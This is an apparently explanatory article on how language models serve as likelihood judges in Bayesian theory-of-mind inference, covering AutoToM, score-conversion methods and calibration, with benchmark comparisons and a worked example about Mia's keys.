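# How language models score hypotheses as likely or unlikely, and where the scoring fails

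## Bayesian inference about an agent, and what the language model is asked to do

People routinely work out what someone else sees, believes and wants from what that person does, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In one long-running approach to modelling it, researchers list what the person might believe or want, work out how probable each possibility would make the behaviour, and compare the possibilities with Bayes' rule. In the last few years, researchers have used language models for parts of this calculation. A model writes candidate statements, such as "Mia believes the keys are in the drawer", and a model then judges whether a statement is likely in a described situation. A program treats the judgements as probabilities and does the arithmetic.

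The arithmetic is old and simple, and the judgements are the part most likely to go wrong. Knowing exactly which quantity each judgement replaces makes it easier to see how.

### From the state of the world to an action

Suppose Mia has come home and wants her keys. The *state* is the true condition of the world at one moment, including where objects and people are. Here, the keys are in the drawer and Mia is in the hall. Her *observation* is what she perceives of that state, which may be only the outside of a closed drawer. Her *belief* is what she thinks the state is, and it can be false. Her *goal* is to have the keys, and her *action* is whatever she does next.

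These five things form a chain. What Mia observes depends on the state, the observation updates her existing belief, and her belief and goal together produce an action. The action changes the state, and the chain starts again. Planning researchers call this structure a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Mia's action depends on her belief and not directly on the state. If someone moved the keys to the basket while she was out, she will still open the drawer, which is why an onlooker can sometimes infer a false belief from an action.

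The onlooker has to run the chain backwards. Bayes' rule gives the recipe for any hypothesis h and evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(e | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(h | e) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The denominator only rescales the posteriors so that they add up to one, so people often drop it and write ∝, "proportional to".

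With the whole chain in play, the likelihood breaks into smaller pieces. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, give the formula for inferring a belief b from a state s and an action a. In slightly lighter notation it reads:

P(b | s, a) ∝ Σ P(a | b, g) · P(b | b′, o) · P(o | s) · P(b′) · P(g)

The sum runs over every earlier belief b′, every observation o and every goal g that the onlooker considers possible. In words:

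- P(a | b, g) is the probability of the action for someone with that belief and that goal. If Mia wants her keys and thinks they are in the drawer, how probable is it that she opens the drawer?
- P(b | b′, o) is the probability of the present belief, given the earlier belief and the new observation. If she expected the keys in the drawer and has just seen it empty, she should no longer think they are there.
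- P(o | s) is the probability of the observation, given the true state. From another room she will hardly see into the drawer.
- P(b′) and P(g) are the priors on her earlier belief and on her goal.

Each factor is a *local conditional*, meaning it involves only a few neighbouring links of the chain. The factors are multiplied because a complete story about Mia needs all of its links to hold. The sum covers every story that ends in the same belief, because the onlooker does not know which one is true.

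The first factor depends on an assumption that observation alone cannot supply. A woman who opens a drawer may want her keys and expect them to be there, or she may want to avoid finding them and choose her actions badly. Both readings fit her behaviour, and the second seems far-fetched only because we already have a view of how people turn wants into actions. Zhang and colleagues make the usual assumption that the agent acts rationally given her beliefs.

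### Mia's keys, worked exactly

Suppose Mia certainly wants her keys, they can only be in the drawer or the basket, and she opens the drawer first. Three hypotheses about her belief have equal priors. If she believes the keys are in the drawer, she opens it first with probability 0.9. If she believes they are in the basket, she opens the drawer first with probability 0.1, to allow for absent-mindedness. If she has no idea where they are, the probability is 0.5.

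| Mia's belief | Prior | Likelihood of opening the drawer first | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys are in the drawer | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.60 |
| Keys are in the basket | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.07 |
| No idea | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the posteriors. The drawer belief is the best guess, but there is still a one-in-three chance that she was simply trying places.

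The three likelihoods can sum to 1.5 because each is conditioned on a different hypothesis about Mia. Only the probabilities of the different actions under a single hypothesis must sum to one. For example, if Mia believes the object is in the drawer, she opens the drawer first with probability 0.9 and the basket first with probability 0.1.

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so halving all three does not change the posteriors. The likelihood ratio of drawer belief to basket belief is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so one opened drawer turns even odds into nine to one. Against "no idea" the ratio is only 1.8, so the same action is weak evidence that priors can easily outweigh. If the onlooker had started with priors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, because Mia often loses things, the posteriors would be 0.36, 0.04 and 0.60, and "no idea" would be the most probable.

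This version skips the observation step. To include it, suppose the keys are in the drawer and there is an even chance that Mia saw them go in. If she did, she believes they are there; otherwise the three beliefs are equally probable, as before. Summing over the two cases gives the drawer belief a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.67, before she acts, and leaves 0.17 for each of the others. After she opens the drawer, the posteriors are 0.86, 0.02 and 0.12. A longer story uses the same method with more terms.

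### From small worlds to open text

Inverse planning is working backwards from actions to the beliefs and goals that would have produced them. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out the idea in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), and Baker and colleagues extended it in 2017 to infer beliefs, desires and percepts together. These models reproduce human judgements well in simple domains.

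They work there because a small world lets the modeller specify every position, line of sight and move. A planning program can then compute what a sensible agent with a given belief and goal would do, so the modeller can calculate the likelihood from the plan instead of guessing it.

Bayesian inference about an agent runs into two problems as the world grows. The first is the number of possible arrangements. A test apartment that Zhang and colleagues reproduce has nine closed containers, counting cabinets, fridge, microwave and stove. If five objects could each be in any of the nine, there are 59,049 possible arrangements, and a belief spreads probability over all of them.

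The other problem is that someone has to specify the model's variables and rules for each story, and more computing power does not fix that. In one of the stories used to test AutoToM, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop, a monkey slips in unnoticed and nibbles the petals, and Kavya starts arranging a bouquet. Any reader can tell whether she believes the roses are fresh. But a hand-built model needs a variable for petal damage, a rule for when a florist notices monkeys, and a probability that florists use spoiled flowers, and a story about something else would need a different set.

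Language models have learned about things like florists from text, but the first systems to use this knowledge kept most of the hand-built framework. BIP-ALM (2024) used a language model to estimate likelihoods inside a fixed POMDP, with symbols that its designers had defined by hand. LIMP (2024) described the variables in ordinary language and added social interaction, but handled only two levels of reasoning about other minds. Both assumed that goals are about finding an object and that beliefs are about where in the home it is. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how later systems relaxed the restrictions on the hypotheses, and then on the structure of the model itself.

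### AutoToM, step by step

AutoToM is the clearest example of the full procedure because a language model does nearly everything except the multiplication. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o as that model.

It first extracts facts through a series of prompts, in which GPT-4o names the person the question is about, copies out that person's actions word for word, and collects the story's information about the state. The program arranges these on a timeline with one step for each action or utterance. GPT-4o then picks which of the five kinds of variable (state, observation, belief, action and goal) are needed to answer the question.

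GPT-4o then proposes a handful of hypotheses, or candidate values, for each hidden variable. It writes them in plain sentences and uses the question and the known facts to keep them relevant. Nobody supplies the list of possible beliefs in advance. AutoToM discards candidates that score very low before continuing.

The program then needs a number for every local conditional. It fills a template with the known side of the conditional, such as a goal and a belief, adds the statement to judge, such as an action, and ends with the options "A) Likely. B) Unlikely." GPT-4o must reply with one letter, and the system converts that choice into a number between 0 and 1. A language model in this role is a *likelihood judge*. Ordinary code multiplies the numbers along each story, sums over the variables that are not part of the question, and rescales. If the answer is still too uncertain, AutoToM adds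 a variable or an earlier moment and calculates again.

In Kavya's case, GPT-4o first chose the variables state, observation and belief. The roses are damaged, but the story gives no indication of whether Kavya noticed, so the calculation returned 0.50 for "she believes they are fresh". With her action and goal added, it returned 0.97. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet has good reason to arrange the roses if she thinks they are fresh, but little reason if she knows about the monkey. The shift from even odds to about 32 to 1 is what a likelihood ratio of 32 would produce, and it required no hand-built model of florists.

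In Mia's exact model, the probabilities of opening the drawer and opening the basket sum to one under each hypothesis. A judge that sees the two actions in separate prompts can rate both as likely, so its scores may not sum to one. Liao and colleagues, who build on the same kind of scoring, call the numbers "local surrogate scores" and warn that the normalised result is not necessarily a calibrated posterior. The procedure is also slow. The February 2025 version of AutoToM averaged about 30 model calls and 11,300 tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) per question.

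### The headline result, and what newer models do alone

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five benchmarks. ToMi consists of short stories in which people don't see an object being moved. BigToM has everyday stories like Kavya's. MMToM-QA uses video and text to follow one person searching an apartment, and MuMA-ToM adds a second person whom the first may be helping or hindering. Hi-ToM asks about beliefs about beliefs, up to four levels deep.

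In the February 2025 version of the paper, AutoToM answered 80.93% of questions correctly, averaged over the five benchmarks, against 63.39% for GPT-4o answering directly. Versions of AutoToM with hand-chosen variables reached 82.68%, so letting GPT-4o choose them lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The version published at NeurIPS later that year has a higher average, 82.43%, according to PaperNotes' *AutoToM*, a summary of the conference paper. The whole difference comes from MMToM-QA, where the score rose from 75.50% to 83.0%. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also cites 83.0% for that test.

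| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM with GPT-4o, February 2025 | AutoToM with GPT-4o, NeurIPS 2025 | GPT-5.4 alone, from Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.00 | 88.30 | 88.3 | – |
| BigToM | 82.42 | 86.92 | 86.9 | – |
| MMToM-QA | 44.00 | 75.50 | 83.0 | 73.84 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.55 | 81.44 | 81.4 | 85.45 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.00 | 72.50 | 72.5 | 87.00 |
| Average | 63.39 | 80.93 | 82.43 | – |

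A gain of 17 to 19 points is large, but accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability. If Mia's three hypotheses had likelihoods of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the drawer would still rank first, even though the posteriors of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would barely distinguish the hypotheses.

The baseline is also less reliable than the table suggests. MMToM-QA questions have two options, so GPT-4o's 44% is worse than guessing. Yi and colleagues had the same model reason step by step before answering and measured 61.4%. On MuMA-ToM, their GPT-4o figure was 41.8%, far below the one in the table. AutoToM's advantage on either test can roughly double or halve depending on which baseline is used.

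On BigToM, AutoToM's inverse planning improved on GPT-4o alone almost only for backward questions, which go from a person's action to her belief. GPT-4o averaged 62.75% on these and AutoToM averaged 75.75%. On forward questions, which go from what a person saw to what she believes or does, the averages were 92.25% and 92.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also write in their NeurIPS abstract that AutoToM outperforms "even large reasoning models", meaning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. AutoToM's average score is higher than those PaperNotes lists for OpenAI's o3-mini (73.9%) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (74.2%). But at least one reasoning model matched or beat AutoToM on each of the four benchmarks other than MMToM-QA, so most of its lead in the average comes from that one test.

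GPT-5.4, from 2026, beats the GPT-4o version of AutoToM on MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM without any added Bayesian inference. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) used simple step-by-step prompting on a different selection of Hi-ToM questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 77.75% and Gemini 3 Flash 92.25%. Both models scored about 99% on BigToM's forward belief questions. Plain false-belief stories no longer seem to be a challenge for newer models. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 put roughly 100% on the place where the character would wrongly expect the object, while GPT-4o put between 43% and 77% on it, depending on the condition.

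Tracking who knows what is harder in conversation. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a 2026 rerun of part of FANToM, a benchmark in which people join and leave a conversation, missing parts of it. The benchmark's strictest measure gives credit only if a model correctly answers every question about who knows what in a conversation. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on that measure, against 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5 for people. One source of error was that models sometimes answered as if late arrivals knew what had been said before they came in.

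The gap on goal questions has barely closed. GPT-5.4's 73.84% on MMToM-QA is an average of 98.00% on belief questions and 49.67% on goal questions, and guessing between the two options would get about 50%. Yi and colleagues found the same split in Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 93.3% and 51.5%. AutoToM, from 2025, gets 69.33% of the goal questions right with a much older model. New models can infer some goals, since GPT-5.4 scores 84.67% on MuMA-ToM's questions about helping and hindering. They seem to have trouble with long searches, where part of the evidence is what a person walked past. Yi and colleagues describe a case in which Karen sees chips in the microwave and leaves them there. GPT-4o has a correct record of events but still concludes that she was looking for chips. A Bayesian calculation would lower the probability of that hypothesis, because someone who wants chips is unlikely to leave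 them behind.

That works only if the language model answers each small question well. Liao and colleagues also ran AutoToM on two small open models, each with about eight billion parameters. AutoToM still improved their scores on MMToM-QA. But on MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM, multiplying the models' poor estimates together gave less accurate answers than asking the models directly. On MuMA-ToM, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 48.33% alone to 37.78% inside AutoToM, and InternVL3.5-8B fell from 47.78% to 30.11%.

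The structure still helps when a strong model does the scoring, though less than with a weaker one. Liao and colleagues' own system, PIP-ToM, keeps the likely-or-unlikely scoring and adjusts the scores according to what each person could have known. Using GPT-4o, it gained between 29 and 51 points over the model alone on their three benchmarks. With GPT-5.4, the gains were about 9 points on MuMA-ToM, 22 on MMToM-QA and 8.5 on Hi-ToM.

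## Turning a likely or unlikely label into a number

AutoToM uses GPT-4o to judge likelihoods and has to convert answers such as "A) Likely" into numbers it can multiply. "Likely" could become 0.99, 0.9 or 0.6. Zhang and colleagues print their prompts in full but give no formula for the conversion. Several formulas are available, and the same answers can produce a confident posterior under one and a vague posterior under another.

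### Five ways to get a score

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for A ("likely") or B ("unlikely"), a program can read the token probabilities of the two letters and compute

score = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose A has a probability of 0.72 and B has 0.08, and the remaining 0.20 goes to replies that break the format, such as one that opens with "The". The score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. Computing the score takes only one call to the model, and the score can take any value between 0 and 1.

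A program that cannot see token probabilities can ask the same question n times, with random sampling switched on, and count the k replies that come back "likely":

score = k / n

A score based on a few samples is coarse. If a model answers "likely" a tenth of the time, five samples will contain no "likely" in 59% of cases. The score is then zero, which permanently rules out the hypothesis because every later product that includes the score is also zero. A standard fix is to add one imaginary answer of each kind, which gives (k + 1) / (n + 2). But with five samples, the scores then range only from 1/7 to 6/7, so no likelihood ratio can exceed 6. Reaching the ratio of 9 from Mia's exact solution takes at least eight samples.

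A simpler option is to ask the model for a number. The model writes "85%", and the program uses 0.85. This method, called verbalised probability, takes one call and works with any model.

A program can also drop the question about likelihood altogether. It puts the hypothesis in the prompt and measures how probable the evidence is as the next piece of text. For a sentence s made of T tokens, following a context c, the summed log probability is

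log P(s | c) = Σ log p(sₜ | c, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the T tokens. The context might say that Mia wants her keys and believes they are in the drawer, and the sentence might be "She opens the drawer."

The last method gives each label a fixed weight. Xu and Fekri (2026), in *NeSyFS*, use one in a planning system for agents that work in text-based households and simulated web shops. The system keeps six imagined futures, called particles. After each imagined step, a language model answers whether the step made progress on the task, and the particle gets the weight

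w = exp(λδ)

Here δ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Xu and Fekri set λ to 1, so a yes gets a weight of e, or about 2.72, and a no gets a weight of 1. The system then draws six new particles at random, in proportion to the weights. If only one of the six got a yes, each of the others still has a 57% chance of being drawn at least once, compared with 67% if all the weights were equal. The weighting is deliberately soft so that good plans can survive a wrong answer. The weight guides a search, and nobody measured it as a probability. If λ were 2.2, a yes would count nine times as much as a no.

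Xu and Fekri also compared their yes-or-no question with a request for a fraction between 0 and 1. GPT-5 made 29, 69 and 53 errors in three test environments with the yes-or-no question, and 89, 132 and 105 with the fraction. The comparison somewhat favors the yes-or-no question. The fraction version counted a step as progress only if the number rose from one state to the next, so an error in either number could make the result wrong. The yes-or-no version also gave GPT-5 a tidier summary of the situation. When GPT-5 read the whole history instead, it made 45, 97 and 89 errors with the yes-or-no question, still fewer than with the fraction.

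| Score | What the program needs | If the model reasons first | If token probabilities are unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(A) against p(B) | Token probabilities of the reply | Reflects only one chain of reasoning | Unusable |
| Share of samples | Many calls | Works | Works |
| Verbalised probability | One written number | Works | Works |
| Summed log probability | Token probabilities of a supplied sentence | Reflects only one chain of reasoning | Unusable |
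| Fixed weight | One label and a chosen λ | Works | Works |

### When token probabilities are out of reach

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and this changes what the token probability of "A" means. Write x for the prompt and r for one chain of reasoning. The probability that the model ends up answering A is

P(A | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(A | x, r)

with the sum running over every chain that the model might write. A program that reads the token probability after one chain gets only P(A | x, r) for that chain. If the chain ends with "so she would probably open the drawer", the letter A is almost certain to follow, however uncertain the model was at the start. Asking repeatedly and counting the answers estimates the whole sum. For a reasoning model, the share of samples is therefore the closest substitute for the token score.

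Token probabilities are often unavailable. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the company's reasoning models have lacked them since o1-preview. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer could get them only with reasoning off, and lost them when requiring replies in a fixed data format. That is awkward for a likelihood judge, whose replies should be in a fixed format. In spring 2026, according to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.4 returned token probabilities with reasoning off, but the same request failed on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

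Some other companies' interfaces don't return token probabilities. Anthropic's *openai sdk*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software library, lists the setting that requests them as ignored. That interface also allows only one answer per call, so collecting a hundred samples takes a hundred calls. Google offered token probabilities for Gemini through an older interface but left them out of a newer one, as a developer complained in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

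The summed log probability is even harder to get, because the OpenAI field in these threads covers only text the model writes. In practice, researchers who want to score their own sentences need a model they can download and run.

### A score for "likely" is not a likelihood

The token score looks properly normalised, since the scores for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to one. But they add up to one over the two labels, and not over Mia's possible actions, as the exact model requires:

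Σ P(a | h) = 1, summed over the possible actions a, for each hypothesis h

One of Zhang and colleagues' prompts asks whether an action is likely given a goal and a belief, and includes the instruction "If it's not certain but it's possible, it's likely." A model that follows this instruction literally judges only whether the action is possible, but Bayes' rule requires the probability of the action given that goal and belief.

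Suppose a judge scores "Mia opens the drawer first" at 0.95 if she believes the keys are in the drawer, 0.40 if she believes they are in the basket and 0.90 if she has no idea. Each score is plausible on its own, since people do open the wrong drawer and someone with no idea may well start with the drawer. With equal priors, the exact calculation gave posteriors of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, but the judge's scores give 0.42, 0.18 and 0.40, which makes "no idea" almost as probable as the drawer belief.

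The "no idea" hypothesis caught up because it is compatible with anything Mia does. In the exact calculation, a hypothesis that allows both actions has to split its probability between them, giving each only 0.5. Scores from separate prompts don't have to add up to 1, so "no idea" scores 0.90 for the drawer and 0.90 for the basket.

The remedy is to score the other action too. Suppose "Mia opens the basket first" gets 0.40, 0.95 and 0.90 under the same three hypotheses. Dividing each drawer score by the total for its hypothesis gives 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50. The posteriors become 0.47, 0.20 and 0.33, which returns the vague hypothesis to its exact value. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses this step in its system, LAIP. A separate model call estimates the action probabilities under each hypothesis, and the program rescales them to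 add up to one before applying Bayes' rule.

Rescaling requires a list of the possible actions. LAIP restricts what the agent can do, so its list is short and definite. For an ordinary story, a person or a model has to write the list, which should include every serious alternative and not repeat an action in different words. The number of scores also grows with the list, because each action needs a score under each hypothesis, and Mia's two actions and three hypotheses already require six.

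Rescaling does not correct the likelihood ratio between the drawer belief and the basket belief. Both hypotheses had the same total, 1.35, so the division leaves the ratio at 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, when the exact ratio is 9.

More places to look make this worse. Suppose there are ten, and someone who believes the keys are in the drawer opens it first with probability 0.9, while someone with no idea picks each place with probability 0.1. The exact ratio between the two hypotheses is again 9. If, under the drawer belief, the judge gives the drawer 0.95 and each of the other nine places 0.40, those nine scores add up to 3.6, and the drawer's share is only 0.95 / (0.95 + 3.6), or 0.21. The drawer's share under "no idea" is the correct 0.1, so the ratio comes out as 2.1 instead of 9.

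### The probability of a whole sentence

The summed log probability avoids the normalisation problem in principle, because the probabilities of all possible texts in a given context add up to one. The more probability the model assigns to "She opens the drawer", the less is left for other continuations.

A language model assigns a probability to a particular wording, but the same action can be worded in many ways. Longer sentences also tend to score lower, because each added token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Six tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.016, and twelve give 0.0002. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens removes the advantage of short sentences, but the scores, converted back to probabilities, no longer add up to one.

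Length matters less in Mia's case because the program scores the same sentence under each hypothesis. The sentence's length and any unusual words affect all three scores in much the same way, so their effects largely cancel in the ratio. These effects don't cancel when the program compares differently worded actions or beliefs.

In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) studied whether more probable text also tends to be correct, using six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, programming and following instructions. They compared eight ways of choosing tokens in open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, most of which had eight billion parameters or fewer.

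When answers to different questions in the same benchmark were compared, those with higher probability were often more likely to be correct. This link was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate. On the instruction-following test, the link was negative for models trained only to predict text.

The link between an answer's probability and its correctness mostly disappeared when Zenn and Geiping compared 32 answers to the same question. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and only the MATH500 benchmark had a positive average. When they chose a final answer by vote, counting each sampled answer once generally worked better than weighting the votes by probability.

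This is a problem for a program that writes several hypotheses about one story and prefers the one with the most probable wording, because that comparison resembles the one where probability did not help. The implications for Mia are less clear, because scoring one fixed sentence under several hypotheses is a different comparison, and the experiments used complete answers of up to 3,072 tokens, many of them worked solutions. But the voting result favours counting samples over weighting them by their probability.

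### Scores that are too close together or too far apart

The error grows with each action. After one action, the scores give a ratio of 2.4 instead of 9. If Mia opens the drawer first on three mornings, with the same belief each time, the exact ratio between the drawer and basket beliefs is 9³ = 729, but the scores give about 13.

| Calculation | Drawer belief | Basket belief | No idea |
|---|---|---|---|
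| Exact, one morning | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Raw scores, one morning | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Rescaled scores, one morning | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Exact, three mornings | 0.85 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Raw scores, three mornings | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Rescaled scores, three mornings | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

All the calculations rank the drawer belief first, but after three mornings the raw scores put "no idea" at 0.44, when the exact figure is 0.15. Rescaling brings "no idea" closer to the exact figure but leaves it too high.

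Multiplying the scores is right only when they come from separate pieces of evidence. If a program asks a judge three times about the same morning, in which someone opened a drawer, it gets three scores for one action and should average them. Multiplying them would count the opened drawer three times.

Scores can also err in the opposite direction. A token score of 0.9 means that A is nine times as probable as B, and a score of 0.999 means that it is 999 times as probable. The model picks A in both cases, so it can choose the right label every time even when its odds are wrong by a factor of 111.

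If the judge gives 0.999 for the drawer belief and 0.001 for the basket belief, one opened drawer counts for more than three mornings did in the exact calculation. Three mornings scored this way give odds of about a billion to one. If the judge scores one action the wrong way round, it takes four more actions at the correct ratio of 9 to outweigh the error.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is close to this. Mark has looked for a salmon in the stove and four kitchen cabinets without finding one. He is now about to open the microwave. From this last action alone, AutoToM assigns a probability of 0.998 to Mark believing the salmon is in the microwave and 0.002 to him believing it is not. The benchmark counts the first answer as correct. But someone who has just opened five other places may be checking each place in turn, and odds of 499 to 1 give that possibility little weight.

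Extreme scores also affect how much evidence AutoToM uses. It measures the uncertainty of its answer by the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, adds a small penalty for each hidden variable, and stops once the total is at or below 0.693. With two possible answers and the penalty in Mark's example, it stops when the leading answer reaches about 0.67. The leading answer was at 0.998, so AutoToM stopped at once, without using the 22 earlier steps of the story. If the scores had been too close together, it would have kept adding variables or earlier steps, and making more calls, even though the evidence was already good enough.

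Raising every score to a power k before rescaling can correct either error, at least on paper. With k = 2.54, Mia's scores of 0.95 and 0.40 have a ratio of 9, "no idea" stays at one half for each action, and the rescaled scores match the exact posteriors. A judge that gives 0.999 and 0.001 needs its differences shrunk rather than stretched, and the right power is about 0.32. A researcher can't tell from the labels which correction a judge needs, so choosing k requires some cases where the true probabilities are known.

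The number assigned to "unlikely" matters a lot because errors at the bottom of the scale do the most harm. Moving a score from 0.99 to 0.999 changes a likelihood ratio by less than 1%, while moving one from 0.01 to 0.001 changes it tenfold.

### What models take "unlikely" to mean

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. For each expression, the researchers asked every model ten times for a number alone and ten times for a number with a short explanation. They compared the answers with an older synthesis of 20 studies of how people interpret such words.

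The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated most of the words in between as more probable than people did. Averaged across each pair, the models' ratings were roughly five points higher for "likely" and "unlikely" (the two ratings sum to about 96 for the models and 85 for people) and just under four points higher for "probable" and "improbable".

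The abstract emphasises that models overrate negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence that they overrate these words more than positive ones is weak. The average difference was about 2.1 points, which was borderline statistically significant, and it was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

A difference of five percentage points in what each label means can matter when the probabilities are used in a ratio. Suppose people take "likely" to mean 70% and "unlikely" to mean 15%, a ratio of 4.7. If a model uses the same words for 75% and 20%, its ratio is 3.75. A program that converts the model's words with a table based on human usage would then overstate the evidence relative to the model's own usage.

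The models rated "possible" at about 51 on average, and people rated it at about 37. The number also varied more between models for this word than for any other expression. Human answers split into two groups, one near zero and one near fifty. This makes "possible" a poor choice for AutoToM's prompt, which uses it to define for the judge what counts as likely.

Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent across attempts, but it didn't remove the overrating, and it could introduce new mistakes. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a probability of 90%. In several trials, GPT-OSS-20B estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing, so it rated "almost certain" at 1%.

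Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a random number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a new query what number that word meant. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 7.1 for GPT-4o and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Llama's result is worse than always answering 50, which would give an average error of about 25. Across 150 trials, no model returned more than 23 different numbers, and GPT-5.4 returned nine, which suggests that models often choose a verbalised probability from a short list.

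All these questions presented the words without context. In earlier work that Petridis and colleagues describe, models gave the same expression a higher number when it came with a statement they treated as true, and this effect was much larger than in people. One number per word may therefore not be enough, even for a single model.

### Fitting the numbers instead of choosing them

In *IDEA*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to learn the numbers from the pattern of a model's answers. Their system makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. A language model first lists relevant factors that can be present or absent, such as stable employment. It then rates up to 256 combinations of these factors on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

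This leaves two unknowns. One is the number φ(V) behind each label V. The other is how much each factor matters, which the system describes with a logistic model:

P(yes) = σ(α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ)

Each f is 1 if its factor is present and 0 if absent. The β terms are the effects of single factors, the γ terms are the effects of pairs, and σ turns the total into a probability. Either unknown would be easy to find if the other were known. IDEA estimates both with expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess and improves the two in turn.

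For each combination, it averages the log-odds that the logistic model predicts and the log-odds that the label currently stands for:

z = ½ · (predicted log-odds) + ½ · log[φ(V) / (1 − φ(V))]

It then refits the logistic model to these values and resets each label to the average z of the combinations that received it. Suppose "likely" starts at 0.75, a log-odds of 1.10, and the logistic model predicts an average of 2.00 for the combinations with that label. Averaging 1.10 and 2.00 gives 1.55, which moves "likely" to 0.82. The process repeats until the label values settle, with fixed bounds keeping the labels in order.

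Learned numbers gave higher accuracy than fixed ones in the tests. With the open model Qwen-3-32B, IDEA averaged 78.6% accuracy on five datasets, compared with 71.8% when a fixed table replaced its learned numbers. The same model's verbalised probabilities reached 73.2%, and its token probabilities reached 71.5%.

In another test, closer to what Bayes' rule requires, the methods had to judge which of two conditions supported an outcome more strongly, or whether they were equal. The score was F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. IDEA scored 0.693 with learned numbers and 0.632 with the fixed table. Verbalised probabilities scored 0.387 and token probabilities 0.309, compared with 0.333 for random guessing. Scores that were right about the decision 70% of the time were about as good as guessing at ranking the strength of evidence. The version of IDEA with fixed numbers was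 also far ahead, so most of IDEA's advantage on this test must come from the factors and the logistic model.

Psychology research only loosely determines these numbers. He and colleagues give "very unlikely" a value of 0.15 when describing the starting point of the fit and 0.05 when describing the fixed table, and they credit both values to earlier research on people. Each time the label occurs, the choice between them changes a product of likelihoods by a factor of three.

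The method also assumes that adding a favourable factor doesn't lower a model's label. He and colleagues checked this on 7,680 pairs of combinations in which one had every favourable factor of the other and at least one more. The combination with more favourable factors got an equal or higher label in 87.6% of pairs, and a lower one in the rest.

A deeper limitation is that the fit uses no data on what really happened. It makes the labels agree with a smooth model of the same language model's answers. The two would agree perfectly if every label meant 0.5 and no factor had any effect. The bounds on the labels and a penalty for predictions on the wrong side of 0.5 prevent that result. The answers can show that "very likely" is further from 0.5 than "likely", but the overall distance between "likely" and "unlikely" depends heavily on those built-in limits. For Mia, that distance determines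 whether an opened drawer counts for 2.4 or for 9.

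## How the wording of a statement changes its score

A likelihood judge scores a sentence, but Bayes' rule needs the probability of the event the sentence describes. Two sentences about the same event should therefore get the same score, and similar wording alone should not give different events the same score.

Most measurements of how wording affects scores come from multiple-choice tests and question answering. Likelihood judging contributes only the prompts themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM without several of its parts, such as the step that adds earlier moments, but they did not vary the wording of the prompts.

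### One object, two names

AutoToM's prompt for judging whether a person is likely to have made an observation requires the statement to be "precise in wording to be likely". The prompt's example is that a treasure chest and a container are different objects. This requirement makes sense for stories in which somebody moves an object from one container to another, because the answer depends on telling the two containers apart.

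Suppose Mia's keys are in a wicker hamper in the hall, she is standing beside it, and the story calls it "the basket". Compare two statements:

- Mia sees that the keys are in the basket.
- Mia sees that the keys are in the hamper.

Both statements are true, but a strict judge might give the first 0.95 and the second 0.05, a 19-fold difference from changing one noun. If the list of hypotheses contains only the second wording, a false alternative such as "Mia sees that the keys are in the drawer" would be twice as probable with a score of only 0.10. AutoToM also drops observations with very low scores, so it may discard the true one before the main calculation.

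A looser judge has the opposite problem. If the hall contains both a basket for letters and a hamper for laundry, and the judge treats the words as synonyms, both statements get 0.95. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the observation no longer helps tell the two places apart.

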